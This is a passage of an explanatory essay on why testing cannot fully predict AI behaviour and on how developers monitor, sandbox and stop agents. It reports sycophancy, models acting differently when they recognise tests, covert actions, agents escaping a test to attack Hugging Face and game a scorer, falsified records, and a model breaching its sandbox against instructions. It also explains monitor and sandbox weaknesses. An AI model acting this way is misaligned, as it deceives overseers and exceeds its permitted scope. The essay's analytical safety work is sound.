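The probabilities also depend on the second model, and changing it changed the results substantially. People don't choose their words by drawing random numbers, and the researchers describe the results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The results are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, or one model before and after a repair, but a company can't use them to estimate how many users will meet the problem.

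### What the estimates depend on

| | Jones and colleagues | Angell and colleagues | Eshra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | word probabilities, or many answers per query | weights | replies only |
| Source of the inputs | same source as the queries in use | a fixed set of requests and rewordings | random prompts built with a second model |
| Source of chance | queries and answers | answers, for each query | prompts |
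| Judge | a fixed sentence or key word | another language model | a count of length or repetition |

A developer with full access could combine the first two methods, using the unsafe variant to measure the risk of each query and the straight line to extrapolate to more of them. An outside tester can only use the third method or pay for a great many answers.

The judge's accuracy matters more for rare events than for common ones. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, the estimate will be about 11 times too high, and taking more samples won't correct it. Counting words avoids this problem, but few dangers can be measured that way. Angell and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model might produce harmful answers that the judge doesn't recognise.

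All three methods require somebody to specify the behaviour in advance. A tester measuring dangerous chemistry advice in GPT-4o after its training on insecure code would have learned nothing about the model's praise for tyrants. The published experiments also mostly cover single replies, while an agent may do harm through a long series of actions that each look harmless.

The methods also cannot find a danger that leaves no trace in the inputs they sample. Suppose one query in a million contains a phrase that sets off a backdoor, and the model otherwise behaves well. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of missing the phrase. The ten highest scores in that sample would come from ordinary queries, and the line through them would forecast only the scores of other ordinary queries. At ten million queries a day, the phrase would set off the backdoor about ten times a day.

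## When behaviour in use differs from behaviour under test

Passed tests are good evidence of how a program will behave in use only if the conditions of use resemble those of the tests. The two may differ in three ways. People may give the program inputs that the testers rarely tried. The inputs may be the same but the surroundings different, including how long the program has been running, what it has stored, and what people do with its answers. Or the program may respond to a sign that it is being tested, and behave differently when that sign is missing.

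A program's inputs may change between testing and use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow but whose buyer drives in it nearly every day. A program's surroundings may change too, as when the Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed because its operators left it running for 100 hours instead of a few. Testers can deal with such cases by trying more varied inputs and running longer trials. If the program responds to signs of testing, neither will help much unless the testers also remove those signs.

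### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. The updated model had become sycophantic, meaning that it was too agreeable. Its replies flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

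OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed its review. The new model generally did well on the offline tests, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it when their thumbs-up ratings, preferences and habits were compared with those of other users. Some of the company's experts who spent time talking to the model said it "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy either, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI relied on the test results and user data and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

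Behaviour in use can differ from behaviour under test partly because the inputs change. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year before, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work. Questions about mathematics would not have exposed the model's tendency to agree with everybody, because a model with that fault can still solve equations.

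People in the user trial typed their own questions, so their inputs should have been close to those of ordinary use, but the setting was less realistic. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone told that a bad business plan is brilliant may well press thumbs-up that afternoon and regret it only months later. ChatGPT can also remember earlier conversations, and OpenAI had seen cases where this made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

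The trial also had a faulty oracle, because it relied on users' approval and so was poorly suited to detecting a fault that came from training the model to win that approval. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

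The trial was also very small compared with ChatGPT's audience, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put at 500 million people a week. If the flattery led one user in 100,000 to do something seriously harmful in a given week, that would be 5,000 people across the full audience. A trial with 10,000 users would have only about a 10% chance of including one of them, and if it did, the average ratings would not reveal that person.

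OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release even when the figures looked good, and to offer some updates to volunteers first. In hindsight, the testers' unease was the best evidence the company had. But OpenAI did not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about models that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to know how much weight such unease deserves in general.

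### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that recognised the official emissions test. In that test, a car's driven wheels turn on laboratory rollers at speeds set by a published schedule, and nobody needs to steer. According to the agency, the software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

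A few comparisons of the kind in Minsky's square-root program are enough to tell a laboratory from a road, provided that the test always looks the same. Volkswagen's software therefore needed no intelligence to do this, and the intentions behind it came from the company's engineers.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the permitted amount. Repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed the software, because the signs by which it detected a test would still have been present. The researchers had not set out to catch a cheat, and they didn't need to see the code.

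### Srivastava's bound

Srivastava's paper, a preprint, calculates how far wrong a tester can be when a model behaves badly only in response to a trigger that is rare in testing and common in use. The trigger can be any feature of the input, such as a phrase or a snowy road. The argument compares two models:

1. One model is safe. The other gives the same answers, except when the input contains the trigger. Each random test input contains it with probability ε, and each input in real use with probability δ.
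2. L is the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. In use, the risks of the two models therefore differ by δL.
3. The chance that m random test inputs all lack the trigger is (1 − ε)ᵐ. When they do, the tester sees exactly the same answers from both models.
4. The tester has to estimate the risk from those answers. Whatever the estimate, its distances from the two true risks add up to at least δL, so it must be wrong by at least half of that for one of the models.

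These steps imply an expected error of at least (δL/2)(1 − ε)ᵐ for one of the two models. Srivastava's own proof goes through a yes-or-no decision about which model the tester has, which loses a factor of two. His theorem states that, for any method of estimation, one of the models forces an expected error of at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in a million and one real input in ten, and always causes the greatest possible harm, so that ε = 10⁻⁶, δ = 0.1 and L = 1. With 100,000 test inputs, the tester's chance of never meeting the trigger is (1 − ε)ᵐ, or about 0.905, and the bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. If the tester sees no failures and reports a risk of zero, the estimate will be right for the safe model but 0.1 too low for the unsafe one, whereas an estimate of 0.05 will be wrong by 0.05 for both.

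By the rule of three, 100,000 clean tests put the failure rate below 0.003%. That limit would hold for inputs like those tested, but in use the unsafe model would fail at more than 3,000 times that rate.

More testing helps if the trigger sometimes appears in the tests. About three million inputs would give the tester a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, and the bound would fall to about 0.001. In Volkswagen's case the trigger was being on the road, which never happened in the laboratory. That makes ε zero, so (1 − ε)ᵐ is always 1 and the bound stays the same however many tests people run.

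The theorem assumes that testers draw their inputs at random. Srivastava has a second theorem for testers who choose each input based on earlier answers, but its bound is tiny, about 0.0000002 with the same ε, m and L, because the triggers in that proof are scattered at random over all possible inputs and so are just as rare in use as in testing. To make a trigger both common in use and practically impossible for a clever tester to find, Srivastava has to assume that someone in the outside world holds a secret cryptographic key and uses it to produce triggering inputs.

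These are all worst cases. The theorem shows that random testing cannot rule out a certain kind of model, but Srivastava writes that it does not imply that typical trained models have such triggers. It also assumes that the unsafe model gives no hint on other inputs that it is unsafe. A real model that reacts badly to a rare phrase might react a little oddly to similar phrases, which a tester could investigate. Experiments are needed to find out whether today's language models respond to signs of testing at all.

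### How well language models recognise tests

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its tendency to say so. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) uses it only for the extent to which a model's outputs are sensitive to cues of testing, and warns that this is not evidence of consciousness. Volkswagen's cars also meet that definition, because they responded to cues of testing.

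Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, including both ordinary chats and records of agents at work. They showed each transcript to a model and asked up to five questions, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need or to be checking how the model would respond. The transcript's score was the share of questions on which the model answered "test".

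The researchers summarised the scores with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Li and colleagues report that Joe Needham's team found figures of up to 0.83 in 2025 with a different set of transcripts, and up to 0.95 for agents. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) found that larger models were better at telling tests from real use.

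Some of this apparent recognition of tests may be a reaction to another model's style, which could raise or lower a model's marks. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations depended on which model had written the replies. Every model they asked rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. The researchers also asked directly whether each conversation was a test or real use, so they regard their results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, provided that the models answer honestly.

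Models sometimes mention, without being asked, that they may be being tested, in the reasoning they write before an answer. AI developers publish the rate at which this happens in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. According to Li and colleagues, the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives 10 to 15% for the same model in behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. The large difference between the figures for Sonnet 4.5 shows how much the rate depends on the tests.

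By early 2026, evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, was interfering with outside assessments. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment of its alignment because it thought the model mentioned testing too often for the results to be reliable (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*). A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, behaved as if it recognised a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. Anthropic discussed evaluation awareness again in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

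Some tests are harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 on invented tasks from AI safety research. The model did not often say it was convinced that it was in a safety evaluation.

What a model writes about testing also seems to be a poor guide to its internal activity. In each of six open models with between 7 and 49 billion weights, Heidari and colleagues found a pattern of activations that distinguished test questions from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of the models' answers didn't mention testing, and the strength of the pattern barely predicted which answers did. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most of the models a randomly chosen pattern predicted this as well. The activations may partly reflect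 that test questions are tidier than real messages, and a model could respond to that difference without representing anything about testing.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The strongest evidence that behaviour in use differs from behaviour under test comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025. The researchers tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that a user would want. In their tests, the training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that this might be a test of their alignment, so the researchers altered the reasoning about being tested. The models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were in a test, and more when they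 reasoned that they weren't. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests, in which case it would not carry over fully to real use.

A sentence such as "this is a test" may accompany a model's good behaviour without causing it. An obviously harmful request, for example, might lead a model both to write such a sentence and to refuse. Some experiments that insert or remove these sentences have found no sizeable effect.

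Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, looked for the cause inside the network. They compared activations during sentences that mentioned a test with activations during the model's other sentences, and selected the 5,000 units that differed most. They then fixed each of these units at its average activation during the other sentences. The share of runs that mentioned testing fell from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and the set of questions, to 1.4% or less.

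Refusals of harmful requests also fell in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They fell even on questions where the model hadn't mentioned testing, so the drop may not be only because the model stopped suspecting a test. On those questions, the refusal rate fell from 56.5% to 46.4% when the researchers held 30,000 units fixed, but only to 54.5% when they held a random set of the same size fixed.

The researchers then repeated the experiment but let through the part of the units' output that directly promotes refusal. This restored about half of the lost refusals while mentions of testing stayed rare. From the comparison, they divided up the fall in refusals:

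| Cause | Share of the fall in refusals |
|---|---|
| The missing sentences about testing | 4–10%, and possibly none |
| The units' direct effect on refusal | 48–57% |
| Awareness that the model doesn't put into words, or other internal changes | 39–47% |

This also weakens some earlier evidence. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed models' willingness to comply with harmful requests by pushing their activations towards or away from a pattern associated with tests. If the same units promote refusal directly, the push may have changed the models' answers by some means other than changing whether they recognised a test.

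Feng's team studied refusals in only one model, though, and the covert actions in the Apollo and OpenAI experiment are a different kind of behaviour. A model can refuse to explain how to make a weapon without considering who is asking, but its decision to hide something from a supervisor depends much more on whether anybody is checking. The sentence about testing might therefore have little effect on refusals and a large effect on concealment.

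Signs of testing have had clearer effects when they appear in the prompt than when they appear in the model's own reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values skewed their answers in a task about donations. Most models showed little or no sign of suspecting a test. When the researchers added a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour, the bias fell greatly in almost all the models. The note may have worked partly as a hint to be careful, but a real user wouldn't give that hint.

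A test can make a model look safer than it is in use, as developers fear, but it can also make a model look more dangerous. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, a researcher's post about 32,170 runs, reports that when a prompt told models that safety researchers were about to review their answers, Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning. Abdelnabi and Salem give examples of how compliance can rise, in which a model carried out a harmful request because its reasoning treated the situation as hypothetical.

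*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* suggests that a program that appears to misbehave in tests may sometimes be giving researchers what they seem to want, although the paper does not rule out real scheming.

These experiments show fairly clearly that cues in a prompt can change a model's behaviour, but it is much less clear that the model's remarks about testing cause the change. Testers can't correct their results just by discarding the runs in which a model says it suspects a test, because other runs may be affected too. Making tests look more like real use, as the West Virginia researchers did with cars, is a better remedy but hard to do fully. OpenAI researchers have tried having a new model rewrite the last reply in real conversations. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine messages at the end of such conversations and then judge their own versions.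 Even with nine messages replaced, the scores depended on which model had written the original conversation.

### Harm during a test

A misleading test can give people a wrong belief about a program. An agent that can act on the outside world can also do damage during the test. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' ability to exploit weaknesses in software when the agents broke out of the exercise and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

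METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. Roughly 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a pass from it, rather than to steal the answers.

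A mistake in the benchmark gave many of these agents impossible tasks, which they could pass only by deceiving the scorer. A faulty test question usually just produces a wrong score, but these gave capable agents a reason to cheat.

The agents knew they were being scored, and this did not make them behave better. They had recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. They were also wrong about the test. They spent most of their effort trying to get round a check on how they had obtained their answers, but METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented that check. A system's behaviour under test may therefore depend on its mistaken beliefs about the test as well as its correct ones.

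Testing the same agents one at a time would not have shown what they could do together. METR found that the group reached goals no agent could have reached alone, partly because some agents ran experiments that risked their own scores to gain information for the others. Each agent's environment included the other agents, though OpenAI had planned the test assuming it wouldn't.

METR's account has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long records of agents' work. Some of the activity was missing from their data, and in about 7% of the records they evaluated, the agents had falsified part of what the record showed, though only on a small scale. The researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential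 material from the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

Developers have to let a system try to break into other computers to find out whether it can, so if they avoid this danger by giving up such tests, they won't know. They can instead treat the test itself as hazardous and set up barriers strong enough for the abilities they are trying to measure. It is hard to judge how strong the barriers must be, because nobody knows how strong those abilities are before the test.

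## Can a system be controlled if its behaviour cannot be predicted?

Developers who put a barrier around an AI system without knowing how strong the system is are trying to control something they cannot predict. Some researchers argue that this is impossible in principle:

1. To control a system, people must be able to predict what it will do.
2. People cannot predict what a sufficiently capable system will do.
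3. People therefore cannot control a sufficiently capable system.

The best-known defences of the second step claim to prove it, either from the halting problem or from the meaning of "more intelligent".

### A proof from the halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) considers a machine that runs a program, R, on the state of the world, D, and acts on the output. The paper calls the machine containable if some strategy blocks its actions whenever there is reason to predict that they will harm people, and allows them otherwise. Such a strategy needs a test, Harm(R, D), that always correctly determines whether running R on D will harm people.

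Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no test can determine, for every program, whether it will harm people. Their proof follows that of Rice's theorem, with "harms people" as the property to detect. They then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, so the test cannot be limited to programs that are easy to check.

The theorem is correct, but it depends on the requirement to allow every harmless action. A guard could instead refuse every program that it can't prove harmless. It would reject some harmless programs, as some compiler checks do, but it would let no harm through if its proofs are sound and its definition of harm is adequate.

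This matters more if the guard rejects most of the useful programs. Alfonseca and colleagues note that the most secure restrictions could make an AI useless, and they think formal verification covers too narrow a class of programs to help with a machine that works on epidemics or climate change. This is a serious problem for neural networks, because nobody can prove much about what a large language model will write, and a guard that required such a proof would reject every model. A guard can still check individual actions, for example by letting an agent read from one folder and write to another.

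*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that engineers reason about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. It adds that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This suggestion fits today's agents poorly, because much of their work is writing and running programs. But the software around an agent can give each program a time limit, and anyone can check whether a program stops within a million steps by running it in isolation for that many steps.

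Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of about 40 tiny programs for a very simple machine with five states. People believed these programs would run for ever but had not proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state cases with a machine-checked proof. But whether one particular six-state program ever stops seems to depend on a hard unsolved problem in number theory.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checks are possible, with an error rate that may be very small but not zero. A checker that made a million decisions a day and got one in a billion wrong would make a mistake about once every three years. But an error rate is an average over a particular mix of cases, and a system that looked for gaps in the checker would change that mix, so mistakes could be more frequent.

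### Predicting a stronger player

Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, because anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) uses this unpredictability as a step in his argument for uncontrollability.

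This argument rules out only precise and consistent prediction of specific actions. Someone may still predict some of a system's decisions, or run a copy of it to see what it does. Yampolskiy himself gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its developers didn't know which moves it would make, but they could predict that it would try to win. He also cites Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some computationally irreducible processes become predictable when described in less detail.

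Chess makes this kind of prediction look easier than it usually is. Deep Blue's developers had written its aim into the program, and it could make only legal chess moves. The developers of a language model may not know what it has learned to aim at, as the experiments with insecure code showed, and knowing that a system will probably succeed isn't reassuring if nobody knows what it is aiming at. Predicting a result also doesn't give anyone the power to change it. Deep Blue's opponent could expect to lose and be unable to prevent it. The developers had control because they could switch Deep Blue off, and because its moves affected nothing outside the game.

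Yampolskiy concludes that completely safe AI will always be impossible but that people can still make AI safer. This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that nobody can control a capable system, since engineers can't make a completely safe bridge either.

### Does a controller need a model?

The first step of the argument, that control requires prediction, has simple counterexamples. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without predicting the weather or who will open a window. It measures the temperature and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. This works only if the heating warms the room reliably and the room cools slowly enough for the heating to keep up.

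W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, used a counting argument to work out how many responses a controller needs. He set out the result, his law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose nine different disturbances can affect a system, and its controller has three possible responses. Suppose also that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each outcome can then come from at most three disturbances, one for each response, so the nine disturbances must lead to at least three different outcomes, whatever the controller does. To keep the outcome the same every time, the controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

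The law doesn't apply in this form if one response leads to the same outcome for many disturbances, so people may still be able to control an AI system that can do far more things than they have responses for. If a computer has no connection to the outside, a thousand different attempts to send a message from it all fail. People also rarely need a single fixed outcome, only one within an acceptable range. But having enough responses doesn't guarantee control, because the controller must also know which one to use.

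In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a paper whose title is its conclusion, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as uniform as possible. If a regulator sometimes gives one response to a state of the system and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes, it could make the results more uniform by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces one outcome for each state, and the simplest of the best regulators also uses one response for each state. Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean this rule that assigns a response to each state.

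The theorem proves much less than the paper's title suggests. "If the room is cold, heat it; if it is hot, cool it; otherwise do nothing" is a model in the theorem's sense, although it contains nothing about walls or weather. A regulator that kept the room at exactly 45 degrees would also count as good, because the theorem defines "good" by how uniform the outcomes are, not by whether they are desirable. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can detect which state the system is in.

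John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, criticised the theorem along these lines in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) and proved a stronger version. In his version, the regulator has to summarise its observations before it receives one of many possible tasks. The best summary must therefore keep all the information they contain about the system's state, which is closer to what people usually mean by a model. A controller with one narrow job, such as blocking all messages, may need very little information about the system, but keeping an agent both useful and harmless, whatever work people give it, requires far more.

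### Limiting what a system can affect

Developers often run an agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach. They can do this without predicting what the agent will try, but they need to know every route by which it could affect the outside world. A sandbox works without waiting for a person to respond, so the agent's speed matters less. But if the developers have missed a route, the agent may use it before anyone notices.

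OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal evaluation in which a model built to work unattended for very long periods was looking for a faster way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the messaging service the company uses. The public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model followed the benchmark's instructions instead. It found a weakness in the sandbox after about an hour and then posted its results publicly. The sandbox had contained earlier models partly because they gave up.

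OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape from its research systems. This is a much harder test than using an older model that soon stops trying, but it can only reveal weaknesses that today's models can detect.

### Gradual release

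Developers can also release a system to a few people at first and to more people later. They have to notice a failure while it is still small, but they don't need to predict it. While its long-horizon model was limited to monitored internal use, OpenAI saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

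The rule of three helps estimate how fast a release can safely grow. After n uses without a serious failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. At that rate, a next stage with twice as many uses could be expected to bring up to six serious failures, and one with ten times as many up to 30, however large n is. A developer who relies on gradual release must therefore be able to tolerate a few failures, so slow release isn't enough for a system where a single failure would be a catastrophe.

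The early users also have to resemble the later ones, and the harm has to show up quickly. The users in OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update seemed to like it. Gradual release can also have another purpose. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI first limited that model to businesses so that they could deal with security weaknesses.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission, or relied on external tools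 when this was unsafe.

OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra without predicting what it would do for each user, because it had evidence that the model overstepped its limits too often. It refused a doubtful case, much as the cautious guard does. Testing is better suited to finding such evidence than to proving a model safe. But OpenAI also gave up improved performance by withholding the model. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain said it was hard to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its scope. OpenAI also set its own standard for release. And withholding a release doesn't prevent harm during a developer's own tests, where the attack on Hugging Face began.

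### Monitoring and stopping

People who monitor a system need to know what trouble looks like and have time to act on it. OpenAI found that checks on single actions could miss a harmful sequence of acceptable-looking steps, so it gave its long-horizon model a monitor that reviews the whole run so far and can pause it. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to kill every process on the machine that it had permission to kill, and the command failed only because it timed out. The replay covered only situations in which people had already seen the model misbehave.

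OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced stronger safeguards after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the target is for the monitoring system to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light. If the alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

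Software can do a lot in these times, even though they are short for people. If an agent takes one action every five seconds, it takes 720 actions in an hour. At that rate, 1,200 agents, about as many as communicated before the attack on Hugging Face, would take 864,000 actions in an hour. As Wiener warned, owners may learn too late that they should have used the off switch.

On 20 September, a model in training reached a public chatbot although OpenAI had meant to keep it offline. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

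*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November. Whenever a research job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. After an order to stop, the job stops getting output within 35 seconds, so each agent in the example above could take seven more actions instead of 720. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused.

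CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only when someone or something has decided to stop the job. OpenAI has not published independent results for the system. A research program that an agent had already started could also keep running without new output from the model.

OpenAI uses a second model to monitor each frontier model in training, and the second model can order a stop without waiting for a person, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. This is faster, but people now depend on the second model, whose behaviour they know mostly from tests. Its task is easier in one way, because it has to recognise trouble rather than predict it.

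False alarms make automatic stopping disruptive. Suppose a monitor checks a million runs a day, ten of them dangerous. It catches nine of those ten and wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand. It will raise about 1,009 alarms a day, only nine of them real. If every alarm stops a run, the developer loses about a thousand harmless runs a day, and if people review the alarms first, the delay returns.

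Monitors also need evidence, such as a model's written reasoning. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI found that model's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Undoing what a system has done

To reverse a system's actions, people need a record of what it changed and a copy of how things were before. OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, but it could not undo decisions users had made on the updated model's advice. Information is also hard to take back. OpenAI quickly closed the long-horizon model's submission on GitHub, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The information in that submission was harmless, but a leaked password would have been just as hard to take back.

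One model's faults can also spread to others. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI recommends developers be able to trace all later uses of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or scoring other models, so that they can remove the effects.

If an action can't be undone, such as publishing a file or sending money, the software can hold it until a person approves it. This keeps the system from acting faster than people can supervise it, but also removes much of the speed that made it useful. The person also has to understand the request, which may be difficult if it is one step in a long plan.

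### Safety cases

Developers who combine these measures still have to judge whether the combination is good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

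On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposals include not rewarding models for cheating, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, and tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds for blocking a run. Several senior managers could each veto a run, and a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The guidelines cover only the reinforcement learning stage of training, not deployment.

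Developers can make a safety case without predicting what a model will do, by arguing that the model has no route to the outside, that a monitor will detect it if it finds one, and that staff can then stop it in time. If each of these three protections fails once in a hundred runs, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million runs. But Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that assuming independence can be unreliable even for ordinary programs. A model that is good at finding gaps in a sandbox may also be good at avoiding a monitor. If the model can defeat all three protections in one run in a thousand, the real risk is about a thousand times the calculated one.

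OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to Raj, every research job in which a model acted as an agent needed an approved safety case. Safety cases introduced that quickly are unlikely to be as rigorous as an airliner's, but somebody has to write down the assumptions, and others can then challenge them.

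### A limit on capability

All these measures assume that people can understand a system well enough to set its limits, judge alarms and review a safety case. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They propose common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and these limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows.

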